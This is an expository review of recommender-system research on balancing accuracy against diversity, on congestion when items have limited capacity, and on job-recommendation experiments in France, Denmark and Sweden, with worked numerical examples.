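Popularity penalties can improve precision by improving the scores. But even with perfect scores, the list with the highest expected precision may not be the most useful to the person who receives it.

Most work on variety treats accuracy and diversity as separate goals and looks for a balance between them. For example, Gogna and Majumdar (2017), in *Balancing Accuracy and Diversity in Recommendations using Matrix Completion Framework*, add a training term that evens out the average predicted rating of different film genres, and try to lose as little accuracy as possible. *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (2026) adjusts the weight between relevance and variety for each user separately, but its experiments tested this on only one user per dataset.

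Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, explain the trade-off by the fact that people can use only a few of the items they are shown. Somebody choosing a film for the evening will watch one, so the value of the list depends on its best film, not on the combined value of all its films.

Suppose a user wants a romance with probability 0.7 and an action film with probability 0.3, and the system has ten slots to fill. A film of the wrong genre is worth nothing that evening. A film of the right genre has a random value drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which means that most are worth less than 1 but a few are worth much more. The system doesn't know which films are the good ones. The expected values are:

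| Romances and action films | Total value of all ten | Value of the best film |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 8 and 2 | 6.2 | 2.35 |
| 7 and 3 | 5.8 | 2.37 |
| 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 2.28 |

Replacing three romances with action films lowers the total by 17% but raises the value of the film the user actually watches by 15%.

This happens because extra films of one genre have diminishing returns. If film values are exponentially distributed, the best of *m* films is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m* on average. The tenth romance adds a tenth of a unit, and only if the user wants a romance, so its expected contribution is 0.07. The first action film contributes 0.3. Replacing romances with action films keeps improving the list until there are seven romances and three action films, when the last film of each genre contributes 0.1.

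The best list thus matches the user's tastes in proportion, 70% to 30%. Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, had already proposed proportional matching as a standard for recommenders. In the model, this match follows from the user's interests and doesn't have to be added as a separate goal.

### How the distribution of values sets the amount of variety

The 70/30 split depends on the exponential distribution. Peng and colleagues prove a more general result for lists that grow long while the number of films the user watches stays fixed. If *p* is the probability that the user wants a given genre, then that genre's share of the best list approaches

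*p*^*γ* ÷ (sum of *p*^*γ* over all genres)

where *γ* depends on how often very high values occur. A lower *γ* means a more varied list. For the user who wants romance with probability 0.7, the theorem gives:

| Distribution of film values | *γ* | Share of romances |
|---|---|---|
| Liked or not liked | 0 | 50% |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 60% |
| Exponential | 1 | 70% |
| Pareto with exponent 2 | 2 | 84% |

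A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so a few films are worth far more than the rest. If its exponent *α* is above 1, *γ* is *α* ÷ (*α* − 1). If values have a maximum *M* and their density near it is proportional to (*M* − *x*)^(*β*−1), *γ* is *β* ÷ (*β* + 1). Here *β* is the shape of the distribution, not the size of a penalty.

The reason is that returns diminish at different rates. With uniform values, the best of nine romances is worth 0.9 on average, so more romances can raise that average by at most 0.1, and the system does better to cover action films. With a Pareto distribution of exponent 2, four times as many romances roughly doubles the value of the best one, so searching for an outstanding romance remains worthwhile.

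The mathematics resembles that of competition between users. With exponential values, the *m*th film of a genre adds *p* ÷ *m*, just as a restaurant with *n* diners is worth *u* ÷ *n* to each of them when *b* is 1. The slots divide in proportion to *p* for the same reason that the diners divide in proportion to *u*. More generally, *γ* corresponds to 1 ÷ *b*. But in Peng and colleagues' model, similar films compete for one user's evening, while a competition term models users competing for one item.

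The theorem describes long lists and is less informative about short ones. For uniform values, Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. With two genres and 100 slots, the best share is within three percentage points of the predicted share if the user in the example watches at most 36 of the films. With ten slots, this guarantee does not apply even if the user watches only one film.

### What precision misses

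*Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2024), the later conference version of the paper, compares variety with accuracy more directly. In this version, users either like a film or don't. Accuracy is the expected share of recommended films that the user likes, which precision tries to estimate. The alternative measure is the probability that the user likes at least one film in the list.

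Suppose the same user likes any film of the right genre with probability 0.5. A list of ten romances has an expected accuracy of 35%, but the user finds something to watch only 70% of the time, because they want an action film on the other evenings. With six romances and four action films, accuracy falls to 27%, but the chance of finding something rises to 97%. The second list would still score worse on a test based on precision.

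For long lists, recommending only romances still gives the highest accuracy, but nearly equal shares of both genres give the highest chance of success, even though the user wants romance more than twice as often. The list with the highest chance of success balances the probability that the user wants a romance but likes none of those offered against the same probability for action films. Each extra film halves that probability for its genre, so one or two more romances make up for the difference in demand, however long the list is.

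If some kinds of item are harder to get right, they need more space. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with supermarkets, where more people buy milk than ice cream but ice cream takes up more of the shelves. Let *q* be the chance that one product satisfies a shopper who wants that type. For long lists, the best share of each type is proportional to

1 ÷ log(1 ÷ (1 − *q*))

If one kind of milk satisfies 90% of the shoppers who want milk, and one kind of ice cream satisfies 20% of those who want ice cream, the shop should stock about ten times as many kinds of ice cream as of milk.

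Variety is less useful when people use much of what they are shown. Peng and colleagues simulated the user in the example with a limit on how many films they could watch. With ten slots, a 60/40 split was best for somebody who watched one or two films, but ten romances were best for somebody who watched five. With 50 slots, even a user who watched ten films did best with a nearly equal split. The usual accuracy measure may therefore be reasonable for a playlist that someone hears from start to finish.

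The trade-off between accuracy and variety also weakens when a system soon runs out of good items, so it is strongest in large catalogues with many good items of each kind. Suppose the chance that a user likes the *i*th best film of a genre is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ *i*^*c*. In a long list chosen for accuracy, romances make up about 84% if *c* is 0.5, 70% if it is 1, and 60% if it is 2. When *c* is above 1, the most accurate list has the same proportion of each genre as the list most likely to contain something the user likes.

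To check whether this holds without fixed genres, Peng and colleagues used Goodreads data on 1,000 readers and 200 books. They represented each book by a vector and tested recommendations for the 206 readers with at least 20 books. One list maximised average similarity to ten books from the reader's history, and the other took the closest match to each of the ten in turn. They then drew another book from the reader's history to represent what the reader wanted that day. The books in the first list were closer to it on average, but the best match in the second list was closer than the best match in the first. The test supports the argument, although it measures a book's value by vector similarity rather than by whether anyone enjoyed reading it.

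Part of the apparent trade-off therefore comes from the accuracy measure. Precision gives full credit for a second or third hit that the user may have no time for, so lower precision does not mean that a more varied list is worse. This cannot explain the gain in the DVD experiment, where each user received only one film, so that gain had to come from a better match between users and films.

### Varied lists can still create a crowd

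Peng and colleagues' model concerns one user at a time, so its best lists do not have to spread users across different items. If 1,000 users all have the 70/30 tastes in the example, the system can give all of them the same seven romances and three action films. The effective number of items is then 10, as it would be if everyone got the same ten romances.

More variety in each list can even reduce aggregate diversity. Suppose half the users prefer romance to action films by 70 to 30, and the other half prefer action films by the same margin. The system ranks the films within each genre in the same order for everyone. If it gives the first group the top ten romances and the second group the top ten action films, the effective number of films is 20. If it gives each group seven films from its favourite genre and three from the other, both groups receive the top three films of each genre, and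 the effective number falls to 12.5.

Variety for individuals can also increase when nobody designs for it. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated users accepting recommendations at different rates over 24 rounds. On data from the music site Last.fm, each user's listening became much more varied as they accepted more recommendations, with every method tested. On Amazon data the effect was mild, and some methods slightly reduced variety at intermediate rates. Purchases across all users can become more concentrated at the same time, as the earlier simulation of Amazon shoppers showed.

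A system could combine variety within lists with a competition term, using diminishing returns to set how many romances a user gets and the competition term to choose which ones. In the 2023 model, this would not make the list worse for the user, because the system cannot tell one romance from another and any seven are equally good. When some romances have higher scores than others, moving a user to a less crowded one lowers the list's expected value, unless the scores are wrong or crowding does real harm.

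## What changes when items really are scarce

When supply is unlimited, spreading users over more items helps them only if it gives them items they like better. When items are scarce, it can also help more directly, by reducing congestion. Each item has a capacity, the largest number of users it can serve at one time, such as 40 seats or a single vacancy. Sending an item more users than that causes congestion, however well the item suits them.

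### Counting the people who get a place

Precision counts a recommendation as right if the user wanted the item, even if it was full. Suppose a system recommends one restaurant to each of 100 people for the same evening. Restaurants A and B have 40 seats each. According to the held-out data, 60 of the 100 people like A and 50 like B, and people go to the recommended restaurant if they like it. If the system recommends A to everyone, its precision is 60%, but A has to turn away 20 of the 60 people who come. If it instead recommends A to 60 people chosen at random and B to the other 40, on average 36 people go to A and 20 go to B. Precision falls to 56%, but 56 people get a table instead of 40.

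Better data do not remove the problem. If researchers testing a job recommender counted only hires as hits, instead of applications, the system would still score a hit for recommending a vacancy to the person who got it, even if it also sent 49 stronger candidates to the same employer. Held-out data record who succeeded against the competition at the time, but new recommendations change that competition.

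A more useful measure is the number of completed matches, meaning users who actually get a table, a job or a school place. Chiang and colleagues cite a study of two dating markets that judged its recommendations by match rates. But a count of matches treats an ideal job and a barely tolerable one as equal. The average benefit accounts for this difference by averaging what each user's item is worth to them, with zero for anyone who gets nothing. Both measures depend on what the system recommends to everybody at once, so researchers need a live trial or a model of how users obtain items.

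### Shared quality and personal fit

Besbes and colleagues use average benefit in a mathematical model that compares public rankings, such as league tables of universities, with personalised recommendations. An item's value to a user is

value = (1 − *ρ*) × *q* + *ρ* × *φ*

where *q* is the item's quality, which is the same for everyone, *φ* is how well the item fits this particular user, and *ρ* sets how much fit matters. Users learn *q* from a ranking, and both *q* and *φ* from recommendations. Without either, they pick blindly.

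The model has as many items as users, and each user takes one. It covers both unlimited supply and scarcity. Under scarcity, each item can go to only one user, and users choose in order of priority from the items left, as applicants do in some admissions systems based on exam scores.

The three restaurants from earlier have qualities of 10, 7 and 4. Ignoring fit, if there are plenty of tables, three diners who pick blindly get 7 each on average, for a total of 21. A ranking raises the total to 30, because all three go to A. If each restaurant has only one table, the total is 10 + 7 + 4 = 21 with or without the ranking, which affects only who gets what. With the ranking, the first diner to choose gets 10 and the last gets 4, whereas without it each could expect 7.

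Once fit matters, the total depends on who goes where. In this table, the second number in a sum is a bonus for fit:

| Diner | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 10 | 7 + 4 | 4 |
| Noah | 10 + 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Olga | 10 | 7 | 4 + 4 |

If the diners know only the ranking, the total averages 24 over the six possible orders of choosing, the same as if they picked at random. If they also know the fit, it averages about 26.8, partly because Mia now prefers B and leaves A for someone else. The best assignment gives A to Noah, B to Mia and C to Olga, for a total of 30, which diners who choose in turn do not always reach.

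### How large the gains are

Besbes and colleagues derive formulas for large markets. If *q* and *φ* both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the average gains are approximately

| | Unlimited supply | One place per item |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, compared with no information | (1 − *ρ*) × *L* | 0 |
| Recommendations, compared with a ranking | (√((1 − *ρ*)² + *ρ*²) − (1 − *ρ*)) × *L* | *ρ* × *L* |

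where *L* = √(2 ln *n*) and *n* is the number of users. *L* approximates how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the average. For 1,000 users *L* is 3.7, but the best draw is really about 3.2 above average, so the formulas overstate the gains in a market of this size. In simulations with 1,000 users, the gains matched the theory closely once Besbes and colleagues replaced *L* with the exact averages.

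The zero is exact for any number of users. Every item goes to exactly one user, so the qualities that users receive always add up to the same total.

When *ρ* is 0.2, recommendations add 0.02 × *L* to what a ranking achieves under unlimited supply, but 0.2 × *L* under scarcity, about eight times as much. This is because, under unlimited supply, a user who picks a well-fitting item of middling quality gives up some quality with no gain to anyone else. Under scarcity, the better place this user passes up goes to someone else, so average quality stays the same. Users are still worse off overall under scarcity. When *ρ* is 0.5, a ranking and recommendations together gain 0.5 × *L* under scarcity, compared with 0.71 × *L* under unlimited supply.

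Users who choose late also gain from knowing how well each item fits them. When 100 of 1,000 items are left, the best available fit is still about 2.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.2 for the first user. Even rough estimates of fit help. If their errors vary as much as fit itself, the gain under scarcity falls by 29%, but users still do better on average than with a perfect ranking alone.

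Li and colleagues made recommendations of Amazon products more diverse by using only the personal part of each score. In the model, the reason to do this is stronger when items are scarce, because the shared part then sends users to the same items without raising their average benefit. The personal part raises that benefit and increases diversity by spreading users across items.

### When a ranking would still help

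A ranking leaves the expected total unchanged only when there are as many places as users, though each item can have several places, as schools do. If only two diners turn up at the three restaurants, a ranking raises their expected total from 14 to 17, because they can avoid C.

Quality must also be worth the same to everyone. If some pupils benefit more than others from a demanding school, the total benefit depends on who gets in, and a ranking could raise or lower it. The gain from recommendations depends on one user's fit with an item being unrelated to another's. But a course that suits one keen mathematician will suit many others, who then compete for it. Besbes and colleagues leave such correlations to future work.

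The model also leaves out much of the harm that congestion can cause. Its users see which places are left and take one, so nobody applies unsuccessfully. In a job market, a ranking that draws many applicants to the same vacancy could leave them worse off than no ranking.

Other changes to the model make less difference. Besbes and colleagues find that a ranking still adds nothing to the average when each half of a city has priority at its own schools, or when a few items are far better than the rest.

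### Who gains when sellers set prices

School places are often free, but holiday flats are not, and sellers can respond to better information by changing their prices. In another version of the model, sellers set prices before buyers arrive, and quality and fit are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a large market with *ρ* = 0.5, the formulas give these averages per buyer and per seller:

| What buyers know | Buyers' benefit, shortage | Sellers' revenue, shortage | Buyers' benefit, 80 buyers per 100 items | Sellers' revenue, 80 buyers per 100 items |
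|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ranking | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Ranking and fit | about 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

"Shortage" here means at least as many buyers as items. Every seller can then find a buyer and charge the full value of the item. When buyers also learn how well each item fits them, sellers raise their prices until only a buyer with a nearly perfect fit will pay, and in a large market they usually find one. Recommendations still create value, but the sellers take almost all of it.

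When there are more items than buyers and buyers cannot tell the items apart, competition between sellers drives prices to zero. A ranking lets sellers of the better items charge for how much better their items are than the best unsold one. This leaves buyers worse off unless there are more than twice as many items as buyers. Recommendations, however, benefit buyers when there are spare items, because a seller who charged extra for a good fit would lose the buyer to an unsold item.

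### Training a system to respect capacity

To use any of this, a system has to take capacity into account. A cap or a competition term does so after the system has computed the scores. Christakopoulou and colleagues instead changed how a vector model learns its scores. They first estimated how many people would use each item:

expected use = sum over users of (chance of following a recommendation × score, squeezed to lie between 0 and 1)

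Training then minimised

(1 − *α*) × prediction error + *α* × average of ln(1 + e^(expected use − capacity))

where *α* sets the importance of capacity. The last term is a penalty for overuse. An item with ten users too many adds about 10 to the sum behind the average, while one with room for five more adds only 0.007.

They tested this on MovieLens film data and on visits to places from the app Foursquare. One version of the model predicted each choice, and another learned to rank items that a user had chosen above items they had not. With *α* = 0.2, the results on held-out data were:

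| Data and version | Overuse penalty, before and after | Error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Films, predicting choices | 11.29 → 1.65 | 0.38 → 0.71 |
| Places, predicting choices | 2.35 → 0.15 | 0.66 → 0.97 |
| Films, ranking pairs | 4.51 → 0.08 | 12% → 14% of pairs wrong |
| Places, ranking pairs | 0.81 → 0.02 | 31% → 28% of pairs wrong |

The accuracy gain in the last row probably comes from how the test was set up, rather than from spreading users out. The data did not include real capacities, so Christakopoulou and colleagues set each item's capacity to the number of users who had chosen it. The penalty therefore gave the model information about popularity, which helps to predict choices. Even a model trained on the penalty alone, without seeing who chose what, got only 17% of the film pairs wrong. When the researchers reversed the pattern and gave popular items the smallest capacities,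 putting more emphasis on capacity made the ranking worse.

Expected use is also a poor guide to crowding, because it adds up scores for all users, including those whose lists do not contain the item. An item with middling scores can seem overused even if it is in nobody's top ten. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that in short lists ordinary models exceeded few of the assumed capacities, and that a larger *α* did not always reduce the excess. A simpler method offers each item only to its highest-scoring users, up to the number of places it has. This method never exceeded capacity, and its accuracy was sometimes above and sometimes below that of the trained model.

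### How many people follow a recommendation

A restaurant with 40 seats can appear in more than 40 people's lists, because most of them will eat elsewhere. Wu, Cao and Xu (2020), in *FAST*, divide the capacity available to the system's users by the share of users who follow the recommendation:

cap = capacity ÷ share who follow

If an estimated 20% of people follow a recommendation, the cap for a restaurant with 40 seats is 200 recommendations. If the true share is 30%, 60 people come and 20 find no seat. If it is 10%, half the seats stay empty. Even when the estimate is right, the number of visitors varies by chance. If the 200 people decide independently, more than 40 will come on nearly half of all evenings. To avoid turning people away, the system needs a lower cap, which will leave some seats empty.

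The share is also hard to estimate. Christakopoulou and colleagues point out that someone who eats lunch at the same place every day will ignore any suggestion at 2 p.m. but may be adventurous at dinner. They had no data on how often users followed recommendations, so they made assumptions about that too.

A cap also means that someone must decide who gets the limited recommendations. If the highest-scoring users always come first, the same people may miss out every time. Wu, Cao and Xu therefore track how often each user has missed out on their favourites and give priority to those who have done worst so far. For a fixed group of users, they prove that the differences between users shrink towards zero over many rounds.

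### When a queue puts people off

The number of people who follow a recommendation can also depend on how crowded the item already is. In *Dynamic Service Recommendation with Congestion-Dependent Joining*, customers see the queue before deciding whether to join. The platform earns money only from services completed by the end of the day, so the objective is the number of completed matches, weighted by price.

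The short-sighted policy recommends whichever service has the highest expected revenue from the current customer:

expected revenue = price × chance of joining × chance of finishing in time

This can lose almost half of the possible revenue, as in an example with two services and one customer arriving each minute. The slow service costs 9.09 and has a 10% chance of finishing with a customer in any minute. Everyone joins it if nobody is there, but only 11% join if somebody is. The fast service costs 1, never has a queue, and attracts 99% of the customers who see it.

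When the slow service is busy, 11% of customers who are recommended it join, and the other 89% leave without joining anything. As long as those who join are almost certain to finish in time, recommending the slow service brings in 0.11 × 9.09, or 1.00, on average, compared with 0.99 for the fast service. The short-sighted policy therefore keeps recommending the slow service. Slightly more people join per minute than it can handle, so the queue never clears for long.

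A better policy recommends the slow service only when it is free and the fast one the rest of the time. The slow service still has a customer every minute, so it earns as much as before, and the fast service earns money from people who would otherwise have left. Over a long day, the average revenue per minute is approximately:

| | Short-sighted policy | Slow service only when free |
|---|---|---|
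| Slow service | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fast service | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.80 |

The short-sighted policy earns something from the fast service because it switches to it near the end of the day, when a customer joining the long queue might not finish in time. It earns about 56% as much as the better policy, and this share falls towards 50% with more extreme numbers.

The short-sighted policy always earns at least half of the best possible revenue. The proof compares it with any rival policy running side by side, with each service working at the same speed in both. Suppose the rival recommends a service. If the short-sighted policy's queue for that service is no longer than the rival's, it could have made the same recommendation for at least as much expected revenue, and it chose something at least as good. If its queue is longer, it already has a customer in the position the rival's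 new customer takes, and that customer will finish at the same time and pay the same price. The rival's revenue from each case is at most the short-sighted policy's total, so the rival earns at most twice as much.

Finding the best policy exactly is impractical because the right recommendation can depend on every queue at once. With ten services and up to 20 people in each queue, there are about 17 trillion combinations. The paper's alternative is to plan, one service at a time, how likely each queue length should be over the day. When a customer arrives, the system uses this plan to select some services at random, then recommends the one with the highest expected revenue. This method accounts for later customers whom a longer queue would deter, and it guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible revenue. The loss comes from moments when several services are selected but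 the system can recommend only one.

Both guarantees rely on long queues putting people off, but a queue outside a fashionable restaurant may attract people. If joining can depend on queue length in any way, and some queues start with people in them, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible revenue unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

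## Evidence from job recommendation

A vacancy usually goes to one person, so job markets are a direct test of whether sending many people to the same item does harm and spreading them out helps. Employment services also have records, which film sites lack, of who applied for a job and who later got one. Some researchers have used past applications to test recommenders that spread job seekers across vacancies, and others have run large experiments with people looking for work.

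### Spreading job seekers with optimal transport

Mashayekhi, Lijffijt and colleagues (2023), in *ReCon*, combined an ordinary job recommender with optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. Each job seeker has a weight of 1 divided by the number of job seekers, and each vacancy must receive a weight of 1 divided by the number of vacancies. The method chooses how much of each job seeker's weight, *f*, goes to each vacancy so as to minimise

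total cost = sum of *f* × *d* over all pairs

where *d* is the cost of matching a particular job seeker to a particular vacancy. Every vacancy must receive the same total weight, so the plan cannot send a crowd to any of them. With equal numbers of job seekers and vacancies, this becomes the assignment problem that the Hungarian algorithm solves.

The cost depends on the recommender's estimate, *p*, of the probability that the two match:

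*d* = ln((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)

Suppose the recommender gives Pia a probability of 80% for vacancy A and 70% for vacancy B, and gives Omar 80% for A and 20% for B. An ordinary recommender would put A at the top of both lists. Sending Pia to A and Omar to B has a total cost of 0, while sending Pia to B and Omar to A has a total cost of −2.23. The plan picks the lower total, so it sends Pia to B. Her probability is 10 percentage points lower for B than for A, while Omar's is 60 points lower.

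ReCon uses this plan to change the scores themselves. It trains the recommender to minimise

recommendation error + *λ* × transport term

where *λ* sets the importance of spreading. The transport term combines the cost of the plan with a penalty on high scores for pairs outside it, so Pia's score for B rises relative to her score for A. Mashayekhi and colleagues solve the transport problem approximately, with an algorithm whose plan changes smoothly as the scores change, because the training needs this.

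The researchers tested ReCon on ten days of applications each from VDAB, the public employment service of Flanders (1,693 job seekers and 2,931 vacancies), and the job site CareerBuilder (3,876 job seekers and 4,337 vacancies). They trained it on the first six days and tested it on the last three.

Their congestion measure uses entropy, another measure of how evenly something is spread. It runs from −1, when the system recommends all vacancies equally often, to 0, when everyone gets the same one. If three vacancies receive 70%, 20% and 10% of the recommendations, the measure is −0.73. They measured ranking quality with metrics such as NDCG, which gives more credit for held-out applications near the top of a list.

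With some values of *λ*, ReCon spread vacancies more evenly than the original recommender and ranked the held-out applications about as well or slightly better. It also compared well with two methods that rearrange recommendations after scoring. Mashayekhi and colleagues plot these results but do not state the size of the gains in the text. This resembles the film results, where recommendations could be spread mildly without reducing accuracy.

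However, a test on held-out applications cannot show whether ReCon would help anyone find work. This test also used only a few thousand vacancies, and ReCon took longer to run than the faster of the two rival methods.

Mashayekhi and colleagues also describe an earlier system for LinkedIn that forecasts how many applications each vacancy will get. It lowers the scores of vacancies likely to get too many applications and raises the scores of those likely to get too few. This is similar to a competition term, but it uses forecast applications instead of current occupancy.

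### Recommending firms to French job seekers

In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with job seekers to test a recommender that limits crowding. They worked with La Bonne Boîte, a site run by the French public employment service that lists firms likely to hire, including some that have not advertised a job. In November and December 2019, they emailed 533,557 job seekers links to specific firms and compared them with 266,740 who got no emails. The original sample had 1.2 million people, but many had left unemployment before the emails went out. The researchers chose 38,810 firms to recommend from the about 98,000 that the site listed in the experiment's 94 areas.

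To decide which firms to recommend to whom, they used a model of how an application leads to a job. A job seeker is less likely to apply to a firm outside their occupation, and the firm is less likely to hire them if they do. The firm also reviews a smaller share of its applications as more arrive:

share reviewed = 1 ÷ (1 + (*a* ÷ *c*)³)^(1/3)

Here *a* is the number of applications per expected hire, and *c* is the firm's assumed capacity to review them. If *c* is 10, a firm reviews 7.9 of 10 applications, 9.6 of 20 and 9.9 of 30. The formula works like a soft occupancy cap, because applicants beyond the firm's capacity add almost nothing to expected hires.

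Within each local area, the researchers chose the recommendation probabilities that maximised expected hires. They then used these probabilities to select at most eight firms at random for each job seeker. Firms that expected to hire more people got more recommendations.

About 19% of job seekers found work over the next four months, and the emails had no detectable effect on this figure. The share who found short-term work rose by 0.14 percentage points from 15.4%, or about 1% in relative terms, but the evidence for this is weak (*p* = 0.09). Short-term hiring rose by about 2% among women, with no gain among men. Two broader statistical tests showed no reliable differences between groups of job seekers, so the result for women calls for some caution.

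The effect was small partly because few people followed the recommendations. Job seekers applied to 7.3% of the firms recommended to them, but Behaghel and colleagues estimate that they would have applied to about 6.2% anyway. It therefore took about 100 recommendations to produce one extra application.

About one in 143 applications to recommended firms led to a hire, compared with an estimated one in 386 if job seekers had applied across all the firms on the site. The success rate was 0.95% at firms with above-median expected hiring and 0.28% at the others, which supports recommending firms with more openings to more people. Spreading job seekers into neighbouring occupations may have lowered their chances of being hired. Of those applications, 0.50% succeeded, compared with 0.75% in people's own occupations, but this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

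Behaghel and colleagues also varied the amount of spreading by randomly giving firms a low or high value of *c*. As a result, the system recommended firms in one group to 41 people on average and firms in the other to 85. The success rate per application was 0.77% in the first group and 0.66% in the second (*p* = 0.09).

The fall in the success rate is consistent with crowding, but its size is hard to believe. The researchers estimate that doubling the recommendations raised applications per firm by only 4% to 5%, because so few people followed them. Even if firms hired nobody extra, the success rate should have fallen by about the same percentage, but the measured fall was 13%. Chance may explain much of the difference, or the extra recommendations may have gone to people who suited the firms less well.

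The experiment also cannot show whether the new hires came at the expense of other job seekers. Behaghel and colleagues looked for such spillovers by comparing the areas in the experiment with areas they had left out. They also compared people who got no emails but faced different amounts of competition from email recipients. Both estimates were too imprecise to be useful.

### Danish regions where most people got advice

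The clearest evidence of crowding comes from Denmark. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) varied the share of job seekers in each region who got advice. Their experiment covered everyone in the country receiving unemployment benefits, about 92,000 people. The advice appeared on a web page that recipients had to visit at least once a week.

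One group saw the number of nearby vacancies in the occupations they had chosen. Another saw up to three alternative occupations, a third saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the site.

In regions where fewer than half of job seekers got advice, either kind of advice alone raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% over the following year. In regions where more than three-quarters got advice, recipients did no better than the control group. The average effects over all regions were small, so an experiment that ignored regional differences would not have detected either the benefit or the crowding.

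Suppose 100 people compete for 20 jobs in shops, and 20 people compete for 12 jobs in care homes. The chance of getting a job is 20% in shops and 60% in care homes. If ten people follow advice to switch from shops to care homes, the chances become 22% in shops and 40% in care homes, so those who switched are better off. If 50 people switch, the chances become 40% in shops and 17% in care homes. Those who switched would have done better to ignore the advice, and those who kept applying to shops have gained.

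Altmann and colleagues similarly found that people who got no advice were not harmed when more of their neighbours got it, and may have benefited slightly. Application records support the same explanation. In regions where most people got advice, those who did applied to occupations where they competed more with one another.

In the example, 32 people find work regardless of the advice. Redirecting job seekers increases total employment only if it fills jobs that would otherwise stay empty, or fills them sooner. Showing that advice helps the people who get it is therefore not enough to show that it increases employment overall.

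The method for suggesting occupations made crowding more likely. For each occupation, the system listed the five most common moves unemployed people made between 2013 and 2016, then suggested up to three of them. It did not consider how many people were getting the same suggestion. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the vacancy counts, which encouraged people to focus on occupations they had already chosen, also stopped helping when most people got them.

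The experiment is strong evidence that crowding can cancel the benefit of recommendations. It did not test whether a competition term would have prevented this, because it varied how many people got advice but not how widely the advice spread them across jobs.

### Personal recommendations in Sweden

Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (*How can AI improve search and matching?*, 2023) recommended individual vacancies on Platsbanken, Sweden's largest online job board. Their system learned from users' clicks over the previous 30 days and listed up to ten vacancies for each user. To limit crowding, it left out any vacancy with more than 200 clicks, which excluded about 15% of vacancies.

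This limit was based on past popularity rather than occupancy, so a vacancy with 150 clicks could still be recommended to any number of users. A vacancy with 60 clicks had about a 50% chance of appearing in at least one list. If it did, it appeared in about 100 lists on average.

The experiment ran from April 2021 to March 2022 with 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. A random half of users saw recommendations, and only a random half of vacancies could appear in them. Users who saw recommendations clicked on the recommended vacancies 44% more often and on others slightly less often. Their total number of applications hardly changed. Among users with employment records, the share who found work rose by 0.4 percentage points from 60.5%, a relative increase of about 0.7%. Another version of the study, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, reports a 0.6% increase and also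 finds limited congestion.

Randomising both users and vacancies made it possible to measure crowding directly. Users who saw no recommendations were 1.5% less likely to get the vacancies that the system was recommending to others than the vacancies it was not recommending. The likely cause was extra competition, because these users had no reason to treat the two groups of vacancies differently.

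Le Barbanchon and colleagues then looked only at vacancies on users' lists, including vacancies that the system chose but did not show. Recommendations raised employment in these jobs by about 2%, which they split into three parts:

| Cause | Effect on employment |
|---|---|
| More applications to these vacancies | +3.1% |
| Lower success rate of the additional applications | −1.0% |
| Crowding | less than 0.1% lower |

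They conclude that congestion was negligible, but their calculation leaves out part of the congestion. It compares users who saw recommendations with users who did not, and both groups faced more competition for recommended jobs that they would have applied to anyway. That loss cancels out, so the comparison measures only the crowding on additional applications. However, both groups may have gained from weaker competition for vacancies that the system did not show.

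Another part of the experiment addressed this problem by leaving out some local job markets. In markets with recommendations, vacancies that the system could not recommend got slightly fewer clicks and applications than vacancies in markets without recommendations, but the differences were not statistically significant. Firms with more recommended vacancies did not hire detectably more people. Some users who saw recommendations may therefore have taken jobs that others would have got.

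The 1.5% fall is also close to what one would expect if each vacancy takes one person. Recommended vacancies got about 2% more applications, which would lower each applicant's chance by about 2% if the number of jobs stayed the same. By this rough calculation, each additional application caused almost as much crowding as it could. Total crowding was small because the recommendations produced few additional applications.

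Recommendations increased employment most at the least popular vacancies, which supports sending people to jobs with less competition. But less popular vacancies may differ in other ways, such as how well known the employer is. The researchers did not vary the 200-click limit, so the experiment cannot show whether the limit helped.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in how many people got recommendations, how similar those recommendations were, and how many people acted on them:

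| | France | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of job seekers who got recommendations or advice | About two-thirds in the chosen areas | Varied by region, from under 50% to over 75% | Half |
| What they saw | Specific firms, chosen to limit crowding | Vacancy counts or common alternative occupations | Personal lists of vacancies, without the most clicked |
| Response | About 1 extra application per 100 recommendations | Changes in the occupations people applied to | About 0.2 extra applications per 100 recommendations |
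| Evidence of crowding | Lower success at firms recommended more often (*p* = 0.09) | Gains disappeared when over 75% got advice | 1.5% lower chance of getting recommended jobs |

The Swedish response can be calculated from two other figures. Without seeing recommendations, users applied to about 0.7% of the vacancies on their lists, and recommendations raised that share by 31%.

The share of people reached cannot explain the differences on its own, because the recommendations in France reached about two-thirds of job seekers with little crowding. The low response probably matters more. The French firms recommended to 85 people got less than one extra application each, on top of about ten they would have received anyway. If people had followed the recommendations ten times as often, those firms would have had almost twice as many applicants as usual. So a recommender that causes little crowding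 in a trial could cause much more if people came to trust it.

Le Barbanchon and colleagues instead argue that personal recommendations cause less crowding than advice about whole occupations, because people with similar jobs can get different vacancies. This is plausible, since the Danish system chose suggestions for everyone in an occupation from the same list of five. But all the Swedish recommendations were personal, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of personalisation from that of the low response.

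Of the three experiments, only the French one varied how many people the system sent to each firm. The Danish and Swedish experiments measured crowding but did not vary the method of spreading job seekers. ReCon varied the strength of spreading, but only on past applications. None of the three experiments compared a recommender that limits crowding with an otherwise identical one that does not. The evidence that crowding harms job seekers is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular way of spreading them helps.

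### Appeal and the chance of being hired

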